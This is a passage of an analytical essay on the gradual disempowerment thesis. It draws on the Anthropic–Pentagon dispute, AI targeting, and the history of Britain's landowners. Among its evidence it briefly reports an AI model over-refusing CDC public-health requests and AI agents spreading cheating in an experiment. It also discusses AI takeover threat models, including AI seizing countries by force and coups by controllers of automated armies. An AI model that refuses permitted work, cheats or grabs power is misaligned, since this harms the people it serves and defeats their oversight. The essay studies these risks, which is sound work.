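Anthropic's restrictions resembled a soldier's refusal, since they put two uses of force and surveillance off limits whatever the government wanted. But the restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, whereas a soldier ordered to fire on a crowd knows the order and can refuse to shoot.

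A model can also refuse requests on its own, but its maker can change what it refuses. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. Removing these unhelpful refusals was sensible, but the same process could remove a refusal that protected people. A single adjustment could change every copy of the model, whereas an army would have to persuade, punish or replace its objectors one at a time.

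Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary almost unlimited power over contractors. If so, the ability to refuse would pass from many soldiers to a few companies, and most of them would have strong reasons not to refuse.

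The government's serious counterargument is that elected leaders, not a company nobody voted for, should decide how the military fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a vital supplier creates uncertainty for the military by keeping control over lawful uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position. Amodei himself accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies.

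A company's veto is a poor substitute for citizens' influence. The people who run the company may have good values, but the public can't vote them out, and the company's customers and investors can change. Soldiers' refusal is different because there are many soldiers and they come from the population. If AI replaced them, the company supplying it would not restore that restraint, whether or not it cooperated with the government.

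### How many people the state still needs

The American state depends on people about as much as it did before chatbots, measured by headcount. The Pentagon still has more than 3 million military staff, civilians and contractors. About 1.3 million of them serve on active duty, and Congress authorised a slightly larger active-duty force for the 2026 financial year than for 2025.

The federal civilian workforce shrank from about 2.4 million to about 2.1 million in 2025, but AI was not the main cause. The Trump administration wanted a smaller government, so it paid staff to resign, froze hiring and dismissed others. Some officials hoped AI would take over part of the work, but the cuts began in January 2025, months before the agreement that offered Claude to all agencies. So the government lost most of these people before it had much AI to replace them.

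The government shutdown of autumn 2025 was close to a test of what happens when staff leave and nobody replaces them. Many air traffic controllers, who had to work without pay, stayed at home. The Federal Aviation Administration then ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 major airports. A fairly small group of government workers could still disrupt travel across the country within weeks, and no AI system could take over from them.

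But total headcount can hide large changes in particular jobs. Emelia Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that an Army corps using Maven could handle targeting with about 20 people. A comparable operation in the 2003 invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000. AI doesn't explain the whole difference, because other technology also changed over those two decades. Even a cut of 2,000 jobs would reduce the active-duty force by only about 0.15 per cent.

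But those 2,000 people would have included many of those who saw the list of targets before a strike. With only 20 people, far fewer can notice that a building is a school, or refuse to go on if they think an attack is illegal. A government could therefore lose much of the restraint that Kulveit and colleagues describe while its army stayed almost the same size. Measuring dependence on humans would require counting the people whose cooperation a particular use of force requires, as well as everyone in uniform.

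### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in lawmaking. Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until they keep only the formal decision. The United Arab Emirates has gone further this way than most countries. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that its government planned to use AI to draft new laws and to review and amend existing ones, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

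The plan is to use AI to draft laws, which the country's rulers still approve. Whether they keep control in practice depends on how often they change or reject a draft. AI would in effect be choosing the rules if ministers approved every draft within an hour, whereas ministers who rewrote a third of them would clearly still be making decisions.

The country is a poor guide to how fast a democracy could move, since its rulers don't face national elections, have long drawn much of their income from oil, and need fewer people's agreement to change how they make law. In the United States, AI can draft a bill in minutes, but Congress still has to pass it and people can challenge it in court. Faster drafting could make the remaining human steps more of a bottleneck, and so increase the pressure to shorten them.

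### What speeds adoption up and what slows it down

Rivalry between countries is the strongest reason to expect rapid AI adoption to continue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state that relied on people for defence would fall behind one that gave more power to AI. Pentagon officials already talk in these terms, and one told Vincent that the department was moving "at wartime speed" to deploy AI faster than its adversaries could adapt.

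War also makes judges more cautious. When the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April, it gave more weight to the military's need to secure AI during a conflict than to one company's financial losses, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Executive orders and central purchasing also let the government adopt or drop AI faster. One agreement made Claude available across the government, and a single post by the president led several agencies to remove it within days.

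Procurement rules have slowed the government's adoption of AI more than the courts have. Anthropic's top secret clearance took 18 months, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it for use. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, officials said ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but both took almost nine months. The Pentagon took less time to remove Claude, about seven months.

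The courts acted within weeks, but neither case was about whether the military should rely on AI at all. The California court suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders 27 days after Trump issued his, which protected Anthropic from punishment. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will have one more supplier to choose from.

Unions can do little to slow the adoption of AI in the US military and administration. Federal law forbids soldiers to unionise, and in March 2025 Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at many civilian agencies. A disaster that the public blamed on AI could have more effect, because it might lead Congress to restrict the technology. The deaths in Minab have not had that effect so far. The Pentagon still uses Maven, now with newer models from other companies.

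## Britain's landowners: from economic decline to loss of political power

The history of Britain's landowners helps show how long a group keeps political power once it matters less to the economy. Governments have used chatbots for only a few years, which is too short a time to show this. In the 18th century, the landowners held most of the country's land and ran its Parliament. Some of their descendants are still very rich, but as a class they have almost no say in how Britain is governed.

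In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that before the Industrial Revolution the English aristocracy owned all the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet somehow missed out on most of the new wealth. He also pointed to kings, who once owned everything and ended up as figureheads. The worry is that humanity could enter an AI boom owning all the capital and still lose control.

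### When the economic decline began

Farming's economic importance declined first. The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two thirds of Britain's national capital around 1700, compared with less than 2 per cent today. According to the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole, farming still produced about a third of national income in 1801. Industry overtook it around 1820, and by 1901 farming's share had fallen to about 6 per cent.

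Landowners didn't feel their shrinking share of the economy as a loss at first, because they were getting richer. Evans, a historian of the period, writes that land remained a worthwhile investment during early industrialisation, and that the greatest landowners strengthened their position, largely at the expense of smaller ones.

Then, in the 1870s, cheap grain and meat began to arrive from the Americas. The historian David Cannadine dates the landowners' financial collapse to between 1875 and 1925, according to the London Review of Books' review of *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy*. But the review criticises his book for its lack of statistics, and *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) disputes the date. It used the official valuations of hereditary peers' estates when they died, and found that their average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression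 and began to decline seriously only with the Second World War.

These valuations leave out land that families had tied up in legal settlements, and rich businessmen who became peers raised the average between the wars. Even so, many landed families clearly fared better than their farms. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* found that gentry in three English counties kept their wealth through the depression by moving it into safer investments.

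The greatest landowners also remained richer than the richest businessmen until 1914, if not later, according to the historian William Rubinstein, whom Scott (2020) cites in *Britain’s inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 ‘millionaire list’*. By 1928, the Duke of Bedford had only the seventh-highest income in the country. The shipowner Sir John Ellerman, the son of an immigrant corn broker, earned more than four times as much. About 90 per cent of the millionaires Scott could name owed their fortunes, made or inherited, to business.

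### When the political decline began

Cannadine puts the peak of the landowners' power in 1870, half a century after industry overtook farming. Landowners then numbered about 7,000 men, plus their families, and dominated both houses of Parliament and the cabinet. According to the New York Review of Books, peers in effect nominated hundreds of members of the House of Commons.

Four reforms reduced this power, at intervals of 35, 17 and 27 years.

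| Year | What the reform did | What landowners still had |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Abolished many seats with very few voters and modestly widened the vote | Control of both houses |
| 1867 | Roughly doubled the electorate, mainly by adding urban workers | Control of both houses |
| 1884 | Gave many rural workers the vote | The House of Lords' veto and most cabinet posts |
| 1911 | Ended the Lords' veto over most laws | The power to delay most laws for about two years |

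The dates for the Commons and the cabinet are less exact than the dates of the laws, because historians disagree about who counts as a landowner. They usually place the end of the landed majority in the Commons around 1885. The Marquess of Salisbury, the last prime minister to govern from the Lords, resigned in 1902, and landed families dominated most cabinets until the Liberals took office in 1905.

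The lag between economic and political loss depends heavily on which economic loss one starts from.

| Economic turning point | Loss of the Commons majority (about 1885) | Loss of the Lords' veto (1911) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry overtakes farming, about 1820 | 65 years later | 91 years later |
| Farm prices start to slump, about 1875 | 10 years later | 36 years later |
| Businessmen overtake the richest landowners, 1914 or later | At least 29 years earlier | At least 3 years earlier |
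| Peers' average wealth starts to fall seriously, about 1940 | 55 years earlier | 29 years earlier |

The first row is closest to what the thesis describes because it compares landowners' political power with the importance of their economic contribution. By that measure, their loss of political power lagged their economic decline by six to nine decades.

The last two rows are worrying for anyone who hopes ownership will protect people. The greatest landowners were probably still the richest people in Britain when the Lords lost their veto, so their wealth didn't save the veto. Parliament raised the top rate of inheritance tax from 20 to 40 per cent after the First World War and to 80 per cent by 1950. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* attributes the decline in peers' fortunes mainly to such outside political and fiscal pressures, which affected old and new peers alike. Many landed families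 lost political power first, which made it easier for others to tax away their wealth.

### Why owning the capital wasn't enough

The AI researcher Beren Millidge uses the aristocracy as his main example in his 2024 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which the original thesis paper cites. He finds it remarkable that a class that had dominated almost every earlier society faded within "merely 100-200 years", even though industrialisation needed huge investments and landowners had most of the capital.

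He first points out that factories and railways offered higher returns than land and were much easier to expand. Landowners could have kept their share of wealth only by investing in everything new, but many industrialists started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their profits, so they didn't need landowners' money. Ordinary investors have the same problem today, because stock market indexes leave out most start-ups.

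Landowners couldn't capture the gains through rent either. A landlord knew roughly how much wheat a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer nearly all of the surplus. But he had no idea how much a cotton mill on the same field would earn, so he charged the market rent and the mill owner kept the rest. Millidge expects human investors to understand an AI economy just as poorly, and to have little control over the companies they own. If AI systems can hold property, some of the gains will go to them and compound.

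He argues that even a small leak is enough. If the original owners lose a fraction $\ell$ of the total in each round of growth, their share after $n$ rounds is

$$s_n = (1-\ell)^n$$

They still have half of the economy after 69 rounds if the leak is 1 per cent, but fall below half after seven if it is 10 per cent. Millidge doesn't say how long a round lasts, but he expects rounds to get shorter as growth speeds up. If the economy doubles each round, seven rounds take about 245 years at 2 per cent annual growth and about 18 years at 30 per cent.

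The formula exaggerates the speed if only newly created wealth leaks. In that case, a leak of 10 per cent would reduce the owners' share by only 5 per cent each time the economy doubled, and they would take about twice as long to lose half of the economy. But the speed would still depend on growth. The landowners' long decline happened while the economy grew by about 2 per cent a year, so it is a poor guide to an economy that grows much faster.

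Replies to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* raised two good objections. One was that reliable AI would remove the landowners' main disadvantages. With such AI, aristocrats who owned 80 per cent of the capital would in effect also have had 80 per cent of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer. Owners would then lose much less of their wealth to other people, although AI wouldn't help them if their government decided to tax or seize their property.

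The other objection was that the heirs of the European nobility are still rich, which is largely true in Britain. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth at death, in today's money, fell from over £20 million in the early 20th century to about £5 million after the Second World War, but recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. The London Review of Books describes a Duke of Buccleuch who, around 1990, still divided his year between three country seats and a London house, with far fewer servants than his ancestors and no political influence. This was relative disempowerment, since he still lived very comfortably. Millidge accepts that most people might have a similar future, with more luxuries than today's billionaires and a share of the economy that approaches zero.

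He expects the transition to take many decades or even centuries, and humans to keep political power after they lose economic power. The British record supports him if economic power means landowners' share of national output, but not if it means their personal fortunes, since the largest of those outlasted the Lords' veto.

### What slowed the political decline

Landowners inherited some of their power. A peer could vote on laws because his father had been a peer, whether or not his estate made money. Citizens of a democracy have a similar protection, because they don't lose the vote when they lose their jobs. But about 600 peers shared a veto over Britain's laws, whereas each voter today is one of millions. And votes protect people only as long as governments hold fair elections and obey the results.

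Deference also helped landowners keep political power. Many people thought it natural for a landed gentleman to represent them, and until Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872, a tenant who disagreed had to vote against his landlord in public. Ordinary people today have no such influence over anyone. The nearest equivalents would be a widespread belief that people should stay in charge, which might last for generations, and AI's training to follow human instructions, which a software update could remove.

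Landowners could also amend the rules that threatened them, and they used this power to make concessions that did little to weaken them. Berman, in *On the Reform Act of 1832*, notes that the Act did not greatly change the elected government or give the vote to masses of new people. First Things' *Aristocrats at Bay* summarises Cannadine as arguing that, despite the reforms of the 1830s, the nobility and gentry were as powerful as ever at the start of the century's last quarter. According to Reviews in History's *Democracy and the Vote in British politics, 1848-1867*, members of Parliament looked for a "resting place" before the 1867 reform, meaning a principle for deciding who could vote that they could defend against later demands. The settlement they reached in 1867 lasted 17 years.

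This is the protection ordinary people could use best, since voters can still elect governments that write their rights and a share of AI profits into law. The landowners' experience suggests that they should be careful about giving rights to others, because each extension of the vote created voters who could demand the next one, and landowners could hardly take it back. Giving AI systems the right to own property or lobby governments might be equally hard to reverse.

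Slow economic growth gave landowners time to use these advantages. Over several decades, a family could sell outlying farms, buy railway shares or marry a son to an American heiress. By 1896, about a quarter of peers were company directors. Ordinary people would lose this time to adapt if AI made the economy grow much faster, and they would also have less to invest than the landowners did.

Another difference makes the precedent less reassuring than its long lag suggests. Landowners lost power to other humans, the industrialists and workers whom the economy and the army increasingly needed. These groups wanted schools, pensions and votes, which the landowners' grandchildren could also use. People displaced by AI would have no guarantee that whoever or whatever gained power from them would want things they could use too.

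### Wars, riots and threats

Kulveit used Britain's kings to show that power can slip away while titles stay the same, but a commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objected that this loss of power had not been quiet. Charles I defied Parliament, lost a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne after defying it again. George III lost the American colonies partly because of an unpopular tax policy, and Louis XVI was executed in France. The commenter argued that British monarchs then gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what could happen if they resisted. The commenter concluded that the true parallel would be AI seizing some countries by force and others surrendering without a fight, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

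Another reply gave a structural reason for the kings' fall. Medieval kings had been useful to powerful lords for settling disputes, and the lords could remove a king who became too unpopular. Kings lost this justification when they began to acquire the absolute power they had long claimed.

The objection is largely right about the decisive moments. The civil war and Charles's execution took place between 1642 and 1649, and James fled within two months after his rival landed in 1688. But the monarchy kept real powers after that, and much of that power faded through disuse. No monarch has vetoed an act of Parliament since 1708 or dismissed a government since 1834, and both practices ended without a war in Britain. Revolutions abroad may have encouraged restraint, but so did the growth of parties that could govern without royal help.

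The landowners' decline followed a similar pattern, with less bloodshed. In October 1831, the Lords rejected electoral reform, and rioters burned part of Bristol. The Lords gave way the following June, after the king agreed to appoint enough new peers to outvote them. In November 1909, they rejected a budget that taxed land. The government then won two elections and threatened to appoint hundreds of peers, and in August 1911 the Lords voted to give up their veto.

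Britain was also one of the gentler cases. French nobles lost many of their feudal privileges in a single night in August 1789, and Russia's Bolshevik government abolished private ownership of land the day after it seized power in 1917. A lag of 91 years is therefore closer to the longest a declining elite could hope for than to a typical one.

It is also a misleading measure of pace, because landowners still had their full veto in 1909, nearly nine decades after industry had overtaken farming, and lost it 21 months later. People who are no longer needed economically might likewise keep their political rights for decades and then have less than two years to defend them.

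## How the speed of one system affects the others

Of the seven cases, the landowners' decline was the slowest, and the spread of cheating among AI agents, which took three rounds of work, was the fastest. Comparing the cases shows what tends to make a change fast or slow, though their speeds differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

### The seven cases compared

| Case | What changed | How fast | What set the speed | Did dependence on humans fall? |
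|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in the United States | Employment in occupations exposed to AI | 19% lower than in other occupations after 3½ years | How quickly firms cut hiring and reorganise | Hardly: less than 0.6% of all jobs at the firms studied |
| Same-sex marriage | Public support in the United States | From 12 to 59% in 28 years | People changing their minds, and younger generations replacing older ones | No |
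| Writing after ChatGPT | Web pages with text that AI wrote or edited | About 24% in less than four years | Individual users' choices | Not clearly: people still decide what to publish |
| Habits among AI agents | Conventions and cheating | Rounds of a game, or months between models | Computing speed and the timing of model releases | Only inside experiments that people set up |
| Oil states | Democracy scores | 15 to 20 points below trend after 30 years | When governments received the profits, and how secure rulers were | Yes for taxes, no for soldiers and officials |
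| Claude in the US government | Adoption, then removal | About two years to adopt, seven months to remove | Procurement rules, orders from the top, links to other software | Little overall, but sharply in some jobs |
| Britain's landowners | Control of Parliament | 65 to 91 years after industry overtook farming | Electoral reform, deference, threats of force | Dependence on landowners fell, dependence on people didn't |

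The AI cases are all fast, but no whole system in them has clearly stopped depending on people. That dependence fell furthest in the oil states and in landowning Britain, where most of the political effects took decades.

This pattern is partly due to timing. ChatGPT is four years old, so no AI case could have lasted for decades yet, and a slow decline in dependence on people that began in 2022 would barely be visible. The older cases also involve only partial replacement. Oil replaced citizens' taxes but not their work, and Britain's landowners lost power to other people.

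How fast a system changes seems to depend largely on how many people have to agree. A person can start using a chatbot alone, and a president can order the government to stop using it, but same-sex marriage needed tens of millions of Americans to change their minds. AI could speed up later changes by reducing the number of people whose agreement matters. One Army corps, for example, used Maven to handle targeting with a small fraction of the usual staff.

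### How one failing system can damage the others

States regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. Through these checks, a system that still serves people could correct one that has stopped doing so, but Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this might not happen.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, culture and the state can spread harm as easily as they can correct it. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence laws and attitudes to smoking. States have taken people's property and used their control of information to make this look legitimate. The researchers accept that the three systems may lose their alignment with people at different rates. But they expect anyone who gains power in a fast-changing system to use it to influence the slower ones, so the differences in speed may not last.

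In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors argued that culture and the economy could easily go wrong together because they are so closely linked. This author worried most that people might come to believe that giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, is good. Davidson replied that the paper had left him wondering why the three systems, if they start out in good condition and reinforce one another, wouldn't keep one another that way.

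Neither argument shows whether the links between the systems will speed up disempowerment or slow it down. The tobacco example supports both, because the companies delayed regulation for decades but eventually failed to stop much of it, and smoking declined in many countries. Throughout that time, smokers and their families were workers, taxpayers and voters, whereas the thesis is about what happens when most people no longer work or pay taxes.

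Using one system to repair another makes people depend more on the system that does the repairing. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it gains economic power over people who no longer fund it. If it protects people from manipulative AI content, it also gains power over what they can say and read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would reduce the danger from this added power, but would also expose the state to any harmful change in voters' beliefs.

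Such repairs are still worth making, but they last only as long as the system that supports them. A benefit scheme, for example, could protect people for fifty years if their government stayed loyal to them that long, but might last only five years otherwise.

The third reason is that the same incentives to use AI act on each system separately. Companies that build AI want less regulation, states want better AI than their rivals, and some people in close relationships with chatbots want others to stop disapproving of those relationships. The economy, culture and the state could therefore change in the same decade without any of them causing the change in the others.

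The US military, for example, adopted AI within about two years, while the technology hardly affected total employment in the country. The military has separate reasons for automating, namely speed, cost and fear of rival armies, which would remain even under full employment.

Job losses could also speed up cultural change. Davidson doubts that culture will change radically if the older generation stays alive. A reply to his notes pointed out that old people lose most of their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the institutions that produce culture. If AI put people of all ages out of work, they could lose cultural influence as fast as they lost their jobs. They might keep more of their political influence, as retired Americans have.

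### Unemployment, protest and repression

Duvenaud described to 80,000 Hours how the state could turn against its people soon after they lost their jobs. In his scenario, once perhaps 30 or 40 per cent of people have nothing to do all day, many become full-time activists for larger government payments, and AI makes them better at it. The government can't function if it tolerates this much disruption, and it no longer needs people to move about freely for work, so it restricts protest and movement.

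Wiblin, the interviewer, noticed a tension in this account, since people would lose their political power just when they were best able to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed that he was arguing the government would crack down because the protests were so effective. He doesn't think a tyrannical party has to win an election first, because any party in office would face the same pressure.

He gave three examples from Canada:

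- During the COVID-19 pandemic, he believes, public health officials wanted longer lockdowns, but the government needed people back at work.
- In the summer of 2025, the province of New Brunswick banned walks in the woods because of the risk of fire, but it allowed industrial work there to continue.
- In 2022, truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement parked in the capital and sounded their horns for weeks. In an automated economy, Duvenaud said, nobody would have a big truck to protest with.

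New Brunswick is the most convincing example, because the province treated people differently in the same fire season depending on whether they were working. The lockdowns are weaker evidence, since governments also had to think about voters and lifted restrictions for pensioners as well as workers. The truckers' protest supports Duvenaud's argument by showing how fast a state can act even when it needs the protesters' labour. The government invoked emergency powers after about two weeks and cleared the streets within days. But it gave up the powers nine days after invoking them, and that quick return to normal doesn't support the argument.

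Governments of oil states buy loyalty as well as using force. People without jobs might likewise protest much less than Duvenaud expects if their payments were large and secure. Repression is more likely if jobs disappear before the government finds a way to tax AI, because it would then have many angry citizens and too little money to satisfy them.

The government would also take a risk by acting early. If all jobs disappeared at a steady rate over ten years, 30 to 40 per cent of people would be out of work after three to four years. The other 60 to 70 per cent would still be working and paying taxes, and could bring the country to a halt with a general strike. They might not strike for the unemployed, though, especially if the unemployed were blocking their way to work.

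Wiblin doubted that competition between countries would be fierce enough to force governments to take away their citizens' freedoms. Duvenaud answered with a story, which he credited to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, about how citizens gained some of their power. Prussia began to educate its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-educated soldiers. The elite disliked the idea, but Prussia had to compete with other armies. If military competition could force rulers to invest in ordinary people, it might also force them to stop doing so.

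AI could make repression easier as well as more tempting. Kulveit and colleagues think that a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens use AI that was entirely loyal to its users, because it could help them organise a protest or a coup. Officials might have AI that obeyed every order, while everyone else had a version that refused to help them resist the government.

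### A simple model of the lag

The next few paragraphs use a model that is this reference's own illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it isn't a forecast.

Let $E$ be the economy's dependence on human work and $S$ the state's dependence on its people. Both start at 1, and 0 means no dependence at all. $E$ falls evenly from 1 to 0 in ten years, and $S$ follows it with a lag of $\tau$ years:

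$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{E-S}{\tau}$$

The state therefore moves towards the economy's level all the time, and it moves more slowly if $\tau$ is large. During the first ten years, the solution is

$$S(t) = 1-\frac{t}{10}+\frac{\tau}{10}\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

After that, $S$ decays towards zero. A lag of 3 years is about how long some autocracies took to become harsher after export prices rose, and a lag of 25 years is about a generation.

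The state may also have reasons of its own to replace people, such as an arms race. To include them, suppose that $S$ also loses 10 per cent of its current value each year:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{E-S}{\tau} - 0.1\,S$$

| Assumptions | $S$ after 10 years | When $S$ reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 3 years | 0.29 | About year 13 |
| Lag of 25 years | 0.82 | About year 63 |
| Lag of 25 years, state has its own cause of decline, economy doesn't change | 0.46 | Never; it levels off at 0.29 |
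| Lag of 25 years, state has its own cause of decline, economy declines too | 0.33 | Between years 18 and 19 |

With the same economic collapse, the state takes either 13 or 63 years to lose nine tenths of its dependence on people, depending on how far it lags behind the economy. A forecast of when AI will replace workers is therefore little help in predicting when governments will stop needing citizens, unless it comes with an estimate of that lag.

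A long lag offers much less protection if the state has its own reasons to automate. In the third row, everyone still has a job, but the state loses more than half of its dependence on people in ten years. Some dependence always remains, because a working population continues to pay taxes and can still strike. This resembles Duvenaud's view that a government of machines wouldn't be very frightening if people were indispensable elsewhere. In the last row, the economy's dependence on people falls too, and the state's dependence reaches 0.1 more than forty years earlier than it would through the lag alone.

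Slowing automation would also delay disempowerment in the state, but by fewer years. If the economy took 20 years instead of ten to stop needing people, the state would reach 0.1 about eight years later with the short lag and between five and six years later with the long one.

The model leaves out two important possibilities, that the state slows down the economy and that people resist. It also measures how much the state needs people rather than how well it treats them, so a smooth decline in dependence could still end in a sudden loss of rights, as it did for Britain's landowners.

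### When the point of no return falls

The lag also affects when people lose their last realistic chance to regain influence. Suppose, for illustration, that the economy becomes impossible to repair from within after 10 years, the state after 30 and culture after 60.

If any one system that still serves people can repair the other two, the point of no return comes in year 60, when the slowest system stops serving people. If people need all three systems to keep their influence, it comes in year 10, when the fastest stops serving them. If they need any two, it comes in year 30.

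Whether the surviving systems can repair the others probably depends on which ones survive. A state that still answers to its voters can do a lot for the economy and culture, because it can tax AI companies, share out the money and restrict harmful products. Wealth seems less useful for repairing a state, since British landowners' money couldn't win back the House of Lords' veto. Culture can change the law, but the campaign for same-sex marriage did so through courts, legislatures and elections that still worked. People who strongly wanted their influence back might achieve nothing if they had no vote and the army no longer needed them.

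The date when the state stops answering to people may matter most, even if jobs disappear earlier and beliefs change later. A coup by whoever controls an automated army could bring that date forward at any time, whatever the condition of the economy.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* suggests putting barriers between the systems to stop failures from spreading. These include limits on corporate political spending, capital controls, and cultural institutions that neither companies nor governments can direct. Stopping companies from buying political influence would be useful at any speed, but a barrier that also stopped the state from taxing companies or supporting musicians would prevent the repairs that make a slow system valuable.

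### Resistance and differences between countries

In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise against a technology when it harms them or they expect it to. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička admits these revolts had little lasting effect by themselves. But he thinks workers threatened by AI may do better, because many are highly skilled professionals who know how to organise. American screenwriters, for instance, made rules on AI one of the demands of their 2023 strike.

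He imagines conflict between people whose income depends on AI, such as the staff of AI companies and their suppliers, and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. This conflict could slow the technology, redirect it or lead to violence. A failed revolt could also strengthen the people in charge and delay reform for decades.

Jedlička argues that society can react before the technology arrives. He calls a reaction strong enough to change the course of AI a "social singularity". If voters restrict AI because they expect to lose their jobs, a forecast of mass unemployment could help prevent it. The political response would then come before the economic change, an order the lag model doesn't allow for.

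The US congressional elections of November 2026 provide some evidence of this. The Democrats won both houses, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). AI had displaced few workers by then, so much of the concern was about future job losses. The AI policy publication Transformer reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, while groups that favour more safety rules did well. In this election, at least, the companies' spending didn't win them the political influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

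Transformer also judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The new Congress takes office in January 2027, and President Trump can veto what it passes. The elections therefore show that opposition can form early, but not that it can slow AI down. Americans elect a Congress every two years, so even a ten-year economic collapse would give them about five chances to respond.

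Differences between countries could also slow the process. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems to soften the effects of job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what people say about it. The United States has so far relied more on voluntary measures. He therefore thinks people everywhere are unlikely to lose their influence at the same time.

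Differences between countries help because people in one country can see what went wrong in another, and a country that moves slowly preserves skills and institutions that others have lost. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI to protect their people might fall behind economically. The most powerful economies could then be the ones whose people have the least influence. Whether these differences last depends on how large an advantage AI gives to the countries that use it most freely. A country could easily keep limiting AI if that meant forgoing 1 per cent of national income, but not if it meant facing an army that could defeat any human one.

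Jedlička says little about dates, though he thinks his mechanisms could operate over "years or decades". He also thinks disempowerment might proceed for a long time much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, until unrest suddenly interrupted it. His critique is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that resistance would come in time or succeed.

### Is there time to respond?

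Davidson thinks that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people would have time to respond once it had started. A coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to react, so people have to prepare for it in advance. He argues that gradual disempowerment would instead unfold in plain sight, and that people would by then understand it much better, have strong reasons to stop it, and be able to use advanced AI to help.

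The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a reason to doubt this in *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, an interview recorded in February 2025. He expects AI to compress a hundred years of technological progress into ten or fewer, but he doesn't expect human decisions and institutions to speed up as much. If the 20th century had run ten times as fast, he says, only three months would have separated the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of 13. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions during the crisis, said that with only 24 hours the Americans would probably have acted much more aggressively.

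At that pace, a two-year term in the US House of Representatives would cover 20 years' worth of technological change. A process could then be gradual, with no single dramatic step, and still be over before a legislature had dealt with the early steps.

MacAskill's comparison to the missile crisis has limits, because the crisis was a confrontation between two governments, and a slow loss of jobs or influence doesn't require a decision overnight. He accepts that some things would speed up much less than others, because experiments and building factories take time. Jobs that AI can only take over with robots might therefore last longer than office jobs. Some institutions can also act quickly when the question is narrow, as a federal court and several civilian agencies did in the dispute over Claude, but deciding how a whole country should share the income from AI is much harder.

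Davidson would answer that AI can speed up the response too. He imagines millions of AI researchers thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people and working for years on making AI serve human interests. This could solve technical problems quickly if the AI could already be trusted to help. It would do less for problems that require people to agree. Duvenaud pointed out that political leaders often choose bad advisers even when good ones are available, and that Europeans could see the First World War coming but could not prevent it. Governments could keep up by letting AI make more decisions, but they would then depend less on human judgement, and that dependence is what people would be trying to protect.

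More time can also make agreement harder. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one of the paper's authors imagined a ruler or company owner who accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which AI takes over. The more people accept such a bargain, the harder it is for others to refuse, because anyone who wants a say later needs power now. The author added that even people who want to cooperate may disagree about how to divide the gains.

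People need enough time between a clear warning and the point of no return to notice the problem, agree on a response and carry it out. The lag model shows why a slow process doesn't guarantee this. If the economy collapses in ten years and the state follows with a 25-year lag, mass unemployment clearly warns everyone while the state still needs its people. But if the state replaces soldiers and officials for its own reasons, it can lose more than half of its dependence on people while employment stays normal, so voters may see nothing to respond to.

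People may also become less able to respond while they wait. *Policy myopia* models governments that lose 8 per cent of their capacity for human decision-making each year if they hand every decision to AI, and another 9 per cent if the remaining capacity goes unused. At 17 per cent a year, they lose half their capacity in less than four years. The simulation reaches the point of no return after about 18 years. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions and rules that direct attention to important problems extend this to about 25 years, and separate, protected budgets for long-term work extend it to 38.

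The 8 and 9 per cent figures are assumptions loosely based on research into how people and organisations lose skills, not measurements of governments that use AI. One of the studies cited in support of the loss through disuse is called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, a title that seems to contradict the claim. The general point is more plausible than the numbers, because people do get worse at work they no longer do.

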